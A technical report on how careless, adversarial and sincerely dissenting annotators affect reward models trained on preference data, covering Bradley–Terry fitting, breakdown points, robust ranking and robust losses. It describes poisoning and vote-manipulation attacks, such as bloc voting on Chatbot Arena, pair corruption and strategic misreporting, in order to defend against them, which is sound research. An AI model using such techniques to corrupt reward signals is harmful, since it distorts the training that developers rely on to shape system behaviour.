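# Disagreement and corrupted annotations in preference data for reward models

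## Preference data, reward models and the kinds of deviant rating

Developers of chatbots usually cannot write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train AI systems. Annotators, who may be paid contractors or volunteers, choose between two outputs. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to outputs people prefer, and then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Errors in the annotators' choices affect the scores and, through them, the system's behaviour.

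Annotators disagree for different reasons. Some click without reading, a few may want to spoil the result, and others read carefully but have preferences that most annotators do not share. A statistical method that protects the reward model from careless or hostile annotators can easily discount the careful dissenters too, because in the data all of them look like people who disagree with the majority.

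### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained a network to predict the choices. For the link between scores and choices they used a much older piece of statistics, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It is the assumption that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score:

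$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A wins 50% of the time at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 95% at a margin of 3. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

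The developer fits the scores by minimising the logistic loss, which for each label is −log σ(score of the chosen output − score of the rejected one). If the model currently scores A 2.2 higher than B, a label preferring A adds about 0.1 to the loss and a label preferring B adds about 2.3. Labels that contradict a confident prediction therefore have a large effect on the scores.

When many people judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the average loss at margin m is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). Its derivative is σ(m) − p, which is zero at

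$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

So the fitted margin is the log-odds of the vote. (This is exact only if the model can set each margin freely. A real network shares its parameters across all comparisons and has to compromise. And a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so in that case only a penalty on large scores, or an early end to training, keeps the margin finite.)

### The annotator matrix

The pooled list of labels comes from a table with one row per comparison and one column per annotator. Each cell holds that person's choice, and most cells are empty. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators in MultiPref, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. Each comparison has four annotations, so under 2% of the cells are filled. Developers typically collect fewer than four, and *ResponseRank*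 (2025) imitated this by keeping one of the four at random. Each annotator can also label few comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people from five countries gave a median of 67 comparisons each, under instructions to follow their own opinion and not an external rubric.

Ordinary training ignores which annotator gave each label. It treats every label as a draw from one common preference mechanism, although, as Liu and colleagues point out, annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Some developers go further and reduce each comparison to its majority label before training. Huang and colleagues note that a 3–2 vote then counts exactly as much as a 5–0 vote.

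Many open datasets are published without annotator identities. HelpSteer2 is one of them, so Huang and colleagues had to use the position of each annotation in the record as a stand-in for a person. Without identities, nobody can check whether two hundred dissenting ratings came from one person or from two hundred people.

### Four reasons for a deviant label

In this report, a label is deviant if it goes against what most annotators chose on the same comparison. Deviant labels can have at least four different causes.

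An honest slip is a sincere annotator's mistake on one occasion, such as a lapse of attention, a misread guideline, or a wrong click. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, class such variation as noise because it hides the answer the same person would otherwise have given. Every annotator makes slips, even when the choice is easy, so Christiano and colleagues built into their model a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted chance that the human chooses the better clip is at most 95%, however much better it is.

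Carelessness describes an annotator rather than a single rating. A careless annotator's labels do not depend on the outputs compared, whether the labels are random or always the same. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, models random choice by multiplying the margin by a "rationality constant". When the constant is zero, the teacher is equally likely to choose either option in every pair. The benchmark models slips separately, as a fixed probability of reversing an answer.

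Random votes can change how chatbots rank. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 published votes from the site and replaced 10% of the labels with random ones. Two of the three chatbots they followed moved by five places. All three appeared in few of the votes, which makes their ranks easier to disturb, so shifts this large are probably not typical of models with many votes.

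An adversarial annotator chooses labels to distort the learned reward, alone or with others. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a developer who recognises his own chatbot's answers and always votes for them. With 10% of the votes, he raised each of the three models by at least four places. The evidence of malice is more ambiguous in data from paid crowd workers. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) reports 54 choices of a plainly worse reply, all by seven workers whose agreement with the others was on average below chance. Random choices would produce agreement at chance level, so these workers' choices were more systematic, but not necessarily malicious, since someone who mixed up the two buttons would produce the same labels as someone who deliberately chose the worse reply.

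The remaining reason is a minority preference, meaning a sincere, stable preference that most annotators do not share. A rating that reflects one is not an error. Kraus and Kroll describe this kind of disagreement as signal and want developers to capture it, at least in tasks where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Zhao and colleagues also deny that such votes are noise, but they note that apathy and a difference of taste are often indistinguishable in any single vote.

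### A hundred annotators

Suppose, for example, that 100 people label every comparison. Sixty hold the majority view, 25 hold a minority view, ten label at random, and five always reverse the majority's answer. Half of the comparisons are shared, meaning that all sincere annotators agree on them. The other half are disputed, meaning that the majority and the minority prefer different outputs. If A is the output that the majority prefers, the expected votes, A to B, are as follows.

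| Annotators | Shared comparison | Disputed comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with the majority view | 60 to 0 | 60 to 0 |
| 25 with the minority view | 25 to 0 | 0 to 25 |
| 10 labelling at random | 5 to 5 | 5 to 5 |
| 5 reversing the majority | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| All 100 | 90 to 10 | 65 to 35 |
| Fitted reward margin | log 9 = 2.20 | log(65/35) = 0.62 |

The example leaves out slips, and real annotator matrices are never this full, but it still shows where bad labels do harm. On disputed comparisons, the sincere votes alone split 60 to 25, a margin of 0.88, and the 15 bad annotators shrink the majority's lead by almost a third. On shared comparisons, the sincere votes split 85 to 0, so the fitted margin is finite only because of the bad labels.

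In the disputed column, the five reversers always vote with the minority, though they know nothing of its reasons. A perfect clean-up would therefore cut the apparent support for the minority's answer from 35% to 29%. The 29% figure is correct, but anyone who judges a filter by how many dissenting votes it keeps would count the drop as a loss.

### What the pooled fit recovers

Suppose the clean-up has succeeded and every remaining label is sincere. What do the scores now measure? One might hope for average utility, the mean over people of how much each output is worth to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary fitting gives something else. They call anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", and in pooled data the annotator's identity is exactly that. Let p(a,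 b) be the share of contexts in which a beats b. The Borda count of an option, a name taken from an old voting rule, is its average winning share against all the options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

They prove that the fitted scores put the options in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a freely adjustable score for each option and a small penalty on large scores. The result holds because, apart from the effect of the penalty, fitting adjusts each score until the option's predicted total of wins equals its observed total. An option that wins more often therefore gets a higher score, regardless of how much anyone cared about each win.

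A fitted reward model can go against a minority with more at stake even when every annotator is honest and careful. This example uses only the 85 sincere annotators and adapts an illustration from Siththaranjan and colleagues. A chatbot advises students on college, and only response B includes a paragraph on the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Sixty well-off students find the paragraph a nuisance and lose 1 point each. Twenty-five poorer students learn how they could pay for college and gain 10 points each. In total B is better by 190 points, but the vote is 60 to 25 for A and the fitted margin is 0.88 in A's favour. Both would be the same if the poorer students had gained only a tenth of a point each. B has the higher total whenever a minority member's stake is more than 2.4 times a majority member's.

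With more than two options, a reward model can also fail to rank the majority's preferred option first. In an example from the same paper, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value option b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values option c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Option a beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Option b loses to a but beats c by 90 to 10, which lifts its Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for a, so the reward model will rank b first.

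A better algorithm could not, in general, recover average utility from the same labels. Suppose half of the people value b at 3 points more than a and the other half value it at 1 point less, so that b is better on average. If the differences were instead 1 point more and 3 points less, b would be worse on average. The votes split 50–50 in both cases, so no procedure that receives only votes can distinguish them.

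That argument treats each person's choice as certain. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model individual choices with Bradley–Terry noise, so people with strong preferences vote more consistently. The votes then carry some information about intensity, but not enough to guarantee the highest average utility. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and a person picks an output of utility 1 over an output of utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, every method that uses one comparison per person has a worst case in which the highest possible average utility is about 2.3 times what the method achieves. Standard RLHF has even weaker guarantees.

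Even so, average utility is not obviously the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that hidden context does not harm the ranking when it acts like independent noise of the same kind on every option, which is roughly how honest mistakes behave. Problems arise when people differ in ways that favour particular options.

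The Borda result also makes it harder to separate malice from sincere dissent, because voters can gain under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. An annotator who likes b best, a second and c least can help b by voting for c over a, because the false vote lowers the count of a, b's main rival. This annotator is hard to classify as either adversarial or in the minority, since the label is false but serves a sincere preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling among the effects to expect from RLHF, along with the erasure of rare but important preferences.

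### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way of at least noticing hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. In place of one score, the model outputs a distribution of scores for each option. One variant fits a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², so that a beats b with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

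where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other variant spreads probability over a fixed grid of score values (ten in their experiments). For a whole dataset they compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that the options themselves account for. A low r² points to hidden context.

They tried this on comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the normal variant, models trained on one objective had an r² of 0.89 or 0.77, while a model trained on the mixture had an r² of 0.53. They then tested the scores on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25% of the pairs. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the grid variant's distribution reduced this to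 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on using the low end of the distribution, since ranking by the same model's average scores favoured the harmful response in 32% of the pairs. The set-up was partly artificial because the experimenters had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt would not reveal the objective.

A wide distribution of labels from the hundred annotators isn't enough to identify its cause, because labels become less consistent both when ten people choose by coin flip and when 25 people hold a different view.

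### Removing fifteen people and keeping twenty-five

The task, then, is to remove the ten random labellers and the five reversers but keep the minority of 25. The obvious approach, scoring each annotator by agreement with the majority's answer, identifies the reversers but cannot separate the random labellers from the minority. The reversers score 0%, and removing them alone gives votes of 90 to 5 on shared comparisons and 65 to 30 on disputed ones, a clear improvement. The random labellers score 50%. The minority also average 50%, because they agree with the majority on every shared comparison and on no disputed one. A cut-off that removes the random labellers therefore removes the whole minority too, and the disputed vote becomes 60 to 0.

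The two groups differ in the pattern of their disagreements. A minority member's disagreements all fall on the disputed comparisons, and the other 24 share them, while a coin-flipper's are scattered over all the comparisons. Seeing this pattern requires the columns of the annotator matrix, with enough entries in each. Anonymous votes reveal only the aggregate preference, a limit that *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) establishes formally. For example, these hundred people split 65 to 35 on a disputed comparison, but the same split would be expected from 30 attentive people who all agree and 70 who flip coins.

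## Breakdown points: how much corruption an estimate can withstand

Agreement with the majority cannot separate the ten coin-flippers from the 25 sincere dissenters, so a developer might prefer to keep all the annotators and choose an estimate that bad data cannot move far. Robust statistics is the study of such estimates. The protection they offer depends on what form the bad data can take and how far an estimate has to move to count as a failure.

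### Contamination models

Peter Huber proposed the classic model in 1964. Each observation comes from the distribution of interest, D, with probability 1 − ε, and from an arbitrary distribution N with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon N.$$

The contamination fraction is ε. As *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) explains, Huber's adversary chooses N without seeing the good observations and can only add bad ones.

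In the strong contamination model described in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024), an adversary of unlimited power inspects all n samples after they are drawn and replaces any εn of them with anything. This is harder to withstand than contamination that only adds bad samples, because the adversary can also delete the most useful good ones.

For preference data, the difference is roughly how much access the adversary has to the data. A malicious annotator who never sees the other labels resembles Huber's adversary, while someone who can edit the finished file is a strong adversary. Neither model specifies who belongs in D. An analyst can put the 25 minority annotators in D, as people whose views the estimate should reflect, or in N, as contamination, and the formulas work either way.

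The fraction ε also depends on whether we count annotators, labels or comparisons. Suppose 5 of 100 annotators are adversarial and four randomly chosen annotators label each comparison. About 5% of the labels are then adversarial, but about 19% of the comparisons have at least one adversarial label. A guarantee that holds for ε up to 10% applies here if ε is the fraction of annotators or labels, but not if it is the fraction of comparisons.

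### Breakdown point and influence function

The breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its uncontaminated value. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that the mean of N observations has a breakdown point of 1/(N + 1), and no estimator can have a lower one. Adding one observation x to N observations with mean m gives a new mean of (Nm + x)/(N + 1), which grows without limit as x does. The breakdown point of the mean therefore tends to zero as N grows.

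The median has a breakdown point of one half. As long as good values outnumber bad ones, the middle of the sorted list lies between the smallest and largest good values, however extreme the bad values are. Once half the values are bad, an adversary can put them all on one side and move the median as far as it likes.

An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be useless. For example, one that returns 7 for every dataset has a breakdown point of 1.

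The influence function describes the opposite extreme, a very small dose of contamination. Let T(F) be the estimate when the data have distribution F, and let δₓ be the distribution that always gives the value x. Then

$$IF(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The influence function of the mean is x − μ, where μ is the mean of the distribution F, so a value twice as far from the mean has twice the effect. For the median m of a distribution with density f, it is 1/(2f(m)) for every x above m and −1/(2f(m)) for every x below. The size of the effect therefore depends on the density at the median, not on how far x is from it. If nearly half the annotators are at +2 and nearly half at −2, few annotators are in between, so a handful of extra people can move the median from one group to the other.

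Even well below its breakdown point, the median has some error. For normally distributed data, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) bounds this error by the sum of a sampling term, which shrinks as the data grow, and a contamination term, which does not. The effect of contamination can be calculated in Huber's model. If all the bad values lie on the high side, the median rises to the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the good data, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 0.57 at 30% and 1.34 at 45%. Collecting more labels from the same pool of annotators would not reduce this shift. In many dimensions, some earlier estimators with the best possible breakdown point do not achieve the best possible error as ε approaches one half, according to *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024).

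### The hundred annotators on one disputed comparison

Take one disputed comparison from the 100-annotator example, and suppose that the developer has estimated a separate reward margin for each person. The 60 majority annotators have a margin of +2, which means that each would choose A 88% of the time. The 25 minority annotators are at −2, the ten random labellers are at 0, and the five adversaries report −M, where M can be any positive number. The mean is

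$$\frac{60 \cdot 2 - 25 \cdot 2 + 10 \cdot 0 - 5M}{100} = 0.70 - 0.05M.$$

If five of the 100 people report a margin of −M, the mean turns negative once M exceeds 14. A person with a margin of −14 would choose A about once in a million comparisons. That is an absurd description of anyone's taste, but on an unbounded scale five people can report a margin more extreme than this and outweigh the other 95. The median is +2 for any M, because 60 of the 100 values are +2 and the two middle values are among them.

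So far the median looks very safe, with a nominal tolerance of 50%. But an adversary who only wants to change the preferred output has no need to push the estimate to infinity. Suppose that majority annotators drop out one at a time and people at −2 take their places (with M at least 2):

| Majority annotators replaced | At +2 | At 0 | At −2 or below | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 | +2 |
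| 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 | +1 |
| 11 | 49 | 10 | 41 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 | −1 |
| 21 | 39 | 10 | 51 | −2 |

Eleven replacements erase the majority's lead and 21 reverse it. On a shared comparison, where all 85 sincere annotators are at +2, the same changes take 36 and 46 replacements. Existing disagreement greatly reduces the number of replacements needed, because the minority already votes the way the adversary wants. The number also depends on the contamination model. If adversarial annotators are added to the group instead of replacing existing members, it takes 21 of them to bring the median to 0, or 17% of the enlarged group.

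### Why one half is the limit

No sensible single estimate has a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimate is sensible here if adding a constant c to every value also adds c to the estimate, which excludes an estimator that always returns 7. Suppose a dataset has an even number of values, and a copy of it has c added to every value. A third dataset combines half of the original values with the shifted versions of the other half. An adversary could have produced this third dataset from either of the first two by replacing half the values. The correct estimates in those two cases differ by c, so any estimate from the third dataset is off by at least c/2 in one of them, and c can be arbitrarily large.

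If 50 annotators give a score of +2, 50 give −2, and we are told that half of them are bad, we can't tell from the scores which half. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) addresses this limit with a method that finds a short list of candidate answers instead of one.

This limit applies to worst-case corruption, and careless labelling does less damage. In the earlier example of 70 coin-flippers and 30 attentive people, well over half of the labels are random, but the majority is still right because coin flips favour neither side.

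### Rankings and the breakdown function

A label is usually a bare choice, so nobody can vote with a margin of −14. And what a developer often wants from a reward model is an order of outputs, which cannot be arbitrarily wrong, since the worst possible error is the exact reverse. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore use a breakdown function, which gives the smallest contamination that moves the result by at least a stated amount δ:

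$$\varepsilon^*(\delta) = \inf\Big\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_{q:\,TV(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\big(T(p),T(q)\big) \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

Here p is the true distribution of rankings among voters, q is the corrupted one, and TV(p, q) is the total variation distance, the share of voters that must change to turn p into q. The distance d between two rankings is the share of pairs they order differently. With two options, the consensus is the majority's choice and the breakdown function is how far the vote is from a tie. For the hundred annotators, it is 15% on a disputed comparison (65 to 35) and 40% on one with broad agreement (90 to 10).

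With more options, the paper studies the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the smallest average distance to the voters' rankings. It proves a lower bound on the consensus's breakdown function for any distribution of voters. It also proves an upper bound that holds if enough voters share the consensus ranking exactly, because the attack in the proof reverses these voters' rankings. In one example with four options, changing less than 5% of the distribution flips more than half of the pairs.

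That example should not be read as typical. Goibert and colleagues show that the consensus is very hard to move when nearly everyone agrees and very easy to move when the voters are close to indifferent. In between, if almost all voters hold one of two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options, a little corruption can change the order of that pair, but any other change takes much more. They propose allowing ties in the consensus. Their merging procedure puts options into the same bucket when the votes between them are close enough to even, and in experiments with four options this made the result much harder to attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A consensus that ties every option cannot be broken, but it gives no information about which options voters prefer. Ties also do not help a minority of 25 out of 85 unless the threshold is loose enough to count a 65–35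 vote as even.

For rules that add up scores, a short argument explains what the tolerance depends on. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, represent each vote as a vector φ and average the vectors. Replacing a share ε of the votes moves the average by at most 2ε times the length of the longest possible vote vector. If the average has to travel a distance r before the ranking changes, no contamination below

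$$\frac{r}{2\,\max\|\phi\|}$$

can change it. This is a pessimistic bound, and in their simulations with 3,000 voters and seven options both rules they tried withstood a good deal more. But the distance r comes from the sincere votes themselves, and a close contest makes it small.

One of those rules is the Borda count, and an ordinary reward model ranks options by it. In the earlier example with options a, b and c, the reward model put b ahead of a with Borda counts of 0.60 and 0.57. Suppose that every annotator judges every pair. Reversing the ranking of an annotator who puts b first, c second and a last takes two wins from b and gives two to a. Option b leads by only 0.1 wins per person, so doing this to 2.5% of annotators produces a tie, and doing it to 3% makes the model learn to prefer a.

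### Bradley–Terry scores when the adversary corrupts pairs

The theorems on rankings assume that every voter ranks every item. Preference data usually cover only some of the pairs, and how much corruption an estimate can withstand then depends on which pairs those are. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) represent the data as a graph with a point for each item and a line for each compared pair, labelled with the share of wins. An adversary who knows the true scores may add, delete or relabel lines. They ask whether the remaining data still determine the true Bradley–Terry scores, assuming the untouched win shares are exact.

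They do so if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, more honest than corrupted lines run between the groups. To see why, suppose an adversary wants to promote some items. Raising all their scores by the same amount changes no comparison among those items or among the rest, so the adversary only has to alter the lines between the two groups. In an example with five items and seven compared pairs, altering three lines lifts the lowest-scored item to second place and another item to first. All seven win shares then fit the false scores perfectly, so nothing in the data reveals the attack.

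Some real datasets can withstand very little corruption. In the two that Agarwal and colleagues first considered, on animated GIFs and YouTube videos, corrupting a single pair was enough to break the majority condition for some divisions of the items. Graphs in which every pair has the same chance of being compared can withstand much more. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the scores in these graphs are identifiable if the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each item's lines, and may not be if the share is above a quarter. This threshold follows from the majority condition. If one splits the items into equal halves, about half of each item's lines cross to the other side, so an adversary who corrupts a quarter of each item's lines, choosing only lines that cross, corrupts about half of the crossing lines.

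To compute the scores from corrupted data, the paper's algorithm uses the fact that Bradley–Terry margins around any closed loop must sum to zero. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2, and if it doesn't, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The algorithm finds such inconsistent loops, removes the suspicious pairs and fits the rest. Its error is of order √(log n / L) for n items and L votes per pair. This is the same rate as without corruption, so below the tolerated limit the bound does not grow with the corruption level ε. However, the proof only covers corruption of up to log(np)/(125 log n) of each item's compared pairs, where p is the chance that a pair is compared. This fraction is never more than 0.8%. In tests with 5% to 25% corruption, the algorithm did much better than the proof guarantees, while the errors of two standard methods rose steadily.

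Sincere disagreement can also make data fail the loop test. In the example with a, b and c, 60% of people prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c. Those margins are 0.41 and 2.20, so a should beat c by 2.60, or with 93% of the vote, but only 60% prefer a to c. We would conclude from the loop test that at least one of the pairs had been corrupted, although every annotator was honest. Several people's averaged preferences may not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores, and the theorem applies only when they do.

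### Bradley–Terry scores when the adversary controls voters

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) lets the adversary control voters instead of pairs, which is closer to the situation with annotators. Of K voters, F are "Byzantine", a computer science term for participants who may behave in any way and coordinate with each other. The Byzantine voters know the true scores, the other votes and the algorithm. The remaining voters all choose according to the same Bradley–Terry scores.

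Rank-Centrality is a popular method that computes scores from a random walk among the items. If the Byzantine voters choose the worse item each time, there are true scores for which the relative error is at least a constant times F/K, and collecting more votes does not remove this error. In simulations with 200 items, the ranking was close to random once about 30% of the voters always chose the worse item.

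Their own method removes voters before computing the scores. For each item, it has a group of voters compare that item with the same set of other items, then adds up each voter's votes under every possible pattern of plus and minus signs. It flags voters whose total is far from the median, and removes them if there are too many for some pattern. The method therefore targets voters who deviate together and leaves isolated deviations, which would cancel out anyway.

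The theorem for the fast version allows any Byzantine share below one half, for randomly chosen pairs. Write ℓ for the logarithm of the number of items, k for the number of votes per pair, and b for the ratio of the largest to the smallest Bradley–Terry weight (the exponential of the score). The relative error is then at most

$$480\,b^{5/2} \times \text{the larger of } \ \ell/k \ \text{ and } \ \sqrt{(\log \ell)/\ell}.$$

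The Byzantine share affects this bound only through k. When the share is (1 − γ)/2, the number of votes required grows as 1/γ², so halving the share's distance from one half quadruples the requirement. The bound tends to zero as the number of items grows, but too slowly to be useful in practice. Datar and colleagues calculate that, with the settings used in the proof, the filter would not remove anyone until there were about 10²¹ items. For their experiments they chose stricter cut-offs by hand, and the method then had roughly half the error of Rank-Centrality against the attack that hurt it most.

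They also prove that no algorithm works for all scores once F is at least K/2. If half of the voters follow one set of scores and the other half follow a very different set, the data look the same whichever half is honest. An algorithm that is usually right in one case is therefore usually wrong in the other.

This filter is likely to remove a sincere minority, because its members deviate on the same comparisons and in the same direction, which is what the sign patterns are meant to detect. In the running example, the ten coin-flippers are more likely to be kept than the 25 dissenters.

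### From corrupted labels to a trained system

A wrong score does harm only if the system trained on it behaves differently. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) bound how much reward the trained policy loses compared with a target policy, given enough data. They assume a fixed dataset of compared trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), one true reward that is linear in known features, and an environment that is linear in the same features. They call their contamination model Huber's, but it is strong contamination, because the attacker inspects the data before altering up to a share ε of the comparisons, outputs as well as labels.

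How fast the loss grows with ε depends on coverage, that is, on how well the comparisons represent the differences between outputs that matter. Suppose that nearly all compared answers differ in politeness and hardly any in accuracy. Then a few corrupted comparisons can determine how much the model values accuracy. The paper has three results:

| Coverage condition | What the data must contain | Growth of the loss bound |
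|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Enough variation in every direction of the feature space | ε^(1−o(1)), nearly linear |
| Low relative condition number | In every direction, at least a fixed fraction of the variation that the target policy would produce | ε^(1/4) |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio, in addition to a low relative condition number | Good representation of the target policy's average features | √ε |

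Reducing corruption from 16% to 1% divides a bound that scales with √ε by four, but one that scales with ε^(1/4) only by two. The "nearly linear" bound for the uniform case is ε multiplied by exp(√log(1/ε)), a factor of about 8.5 at ε = 1%, so it is somewhat looser than the phrase suggests. All the bounds also grow with the number of features and the length of the trajectories. Mandal and colleagues have tried the approach only in a simulated grid world, and they list fine-tuning language models as an open problem.

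This scheme estimates the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. The algorithm fits the scores, drops the share ε of comparisons that are least likely under the fit, refits, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. Applied to the hundred annotators with ε = 15%, the true share of bad labels, the best trimmed fit would drop all ten dissenting votes on each shared comparison and 20 of the 35 on each disputed one. The disputed vote becomes 65 to 15, a margin of 1.47. The margin is 0.88 among the sincere annotators alone and 0.62 with no trimming, so the trimmed estimate is further from the sincere one than the untrimmed estimate was. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a single true reward, but it shows how much the theorem depends on that assumption.

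Nika, Mandal and colleagues extend the theory to several agents, each with its own preference label on every sample, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The target is then an equilibrium, where no agent gains by deviating alone. The bound is again nearly linear in ε under uniform coverage, but scales as √ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it. Separate labels remove the need to assume a common reward, but the first algorithms for both cases are computationally intractable, and a reasonably efficient one exists only for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

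### Robustness and minority influence

An estimate that is robust to corrupted annotators is also insensitive to a sincere minority of the same size, whatever algorithm produces it. Let T(X) be the estimate from a group X of n annotators, and suppose that T is robust in the sense that replacing any εn of them with anyone at all changes the estimate by at most η. Consider a group in which everybody holds the majority view. If εn of them are replaced with people who sincerely hold the opposite view, the estimate still changes by at most η, because the assumption covers honest replacements as well as corrupt ones.

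In the Pell Grant example, 60 students lose 1 point each and 25 gain 10 each. If the developer could ask for these values directly, the mean would be +2.2, in favour of the paragraph, and the median would be −1. The median would also be −1 if the 25 poorer students agreed with the rest, so their answers don't affect it. The mean does depend heavily on how much they gain, but one false answer can change its sign. If all 85 students lose 1 point and one of them claims a gain of 85, the mean becomes positive.

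Larger minorities do not automatically escape. If any five of the hundred annotators can move the estimate by at most 0.1, then any 25 can move it by at most 0.5, since one can replace them five at a time. (This requires the limit to hold for every possible group. An estimate that is hard to move only when people mostly agree can still respond strongly to a large minority.)

Let R(ε) be the largest change in an estimate that replacing a share ε of the data can cause, and S(ε) the largest change when the replacements are sincere. For the mean, R is infinite but S is finite, because real preferences are not infinitely strong. Capping everyone's margin at 3 in either direction closes most of that gap. An adversary who replaces a majority annotator then moves the mean of the hundred margins by at most 0.05, compared with 0.04 for an honest dissenter at −2, who keeps full weight. It is reasonable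 to ask a robust method to bring R down towards S, but since S can never exceed R, bringing R close to zero would bring S close to zero as well.

These limits apply to methods that return one answer from the labels alone. A method that returns two reward models, one at +2 and one at −2, does not have to decide which group is right, though someone must later decide which model to use for whom. With answers to many comparisons, a developer can separate the coin-flippers from the minority, and a small set of trusted labels could show that the reversers are wrong on questions where all sincere annotators agree. An adversary who copies a minority member's answers on every comparison would defeat both checks. Detecting such an adversary requires evidence from outside the labels, such as proof that five accounts belong to one person.

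## Losses that discount individual labels

Every label adds its own term to the logistic loss, so a developer can limit the damage from bad labels by changing the shape of that term. This approach doesn't require annotator identities, but it discounts a label based only on how well that label fits scores learned from all the others.

### A correction for every label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, call their method R³M. It adds a correction δ for each label i to the Bradley–Terry formula:

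$$P(\text{label } i) = \sigma(m_i + \delta_i),$$

where m is the model's margin for the chosen output over the rejected one. Suppose the model scores the chosen output 3 points below the rejected one. The label then has a probability of 5%, and contradicts the scores strongly. A correction of 5 raises the probability to 88%, and the scores no longer have to move to accommodate the label.

Free corrections would explain away every label, so R³M charges for them. It minimises the sum over labels of

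$$-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|.$$

The charge is an L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of the correction, and penalties of this kind set most corrections to exactly zero. For a positive δ the derivative is σ(m + δ) − 1 + λ, which is zero when the corrected probability equals 1 − λ. The best correction at a given margin is therefore

$$\delta_i = \max\big(\log(1/\lambda - 1) - m_i,\ 0\big).$$

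With λ = 0.2, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is log 4, or 1.39, so a label with a margin of 3 needs no correction. A label with a margin of −3 gets a correction δ of 4.39, which raises its probability to 80%. Training alternates between computing δ with this formula and taking an ordinary gradient step on the scores. The corrections add almost no computation, and a positive δ also marks a label as suspect.

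### The same method as a capped loss

Substituting the best δ back into the objective removes it altogether. With c = log(1/λ − 1), what remains is

$$L_\lambda(m) = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(m) & m \ge c,\\ -\log(1-\lambda) + \lambda(c-m) & m < c.\end{cases}$$

This is the logistic loss with the part steeper than slope −λ replaced by a straight line of that slope. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the margin m has magnitude 1 − σ(m), which approaches 1 when the model's scores strongly contradict the label. Under R³M, the magnitude is the smaller of 1 − σ(m) and λ.

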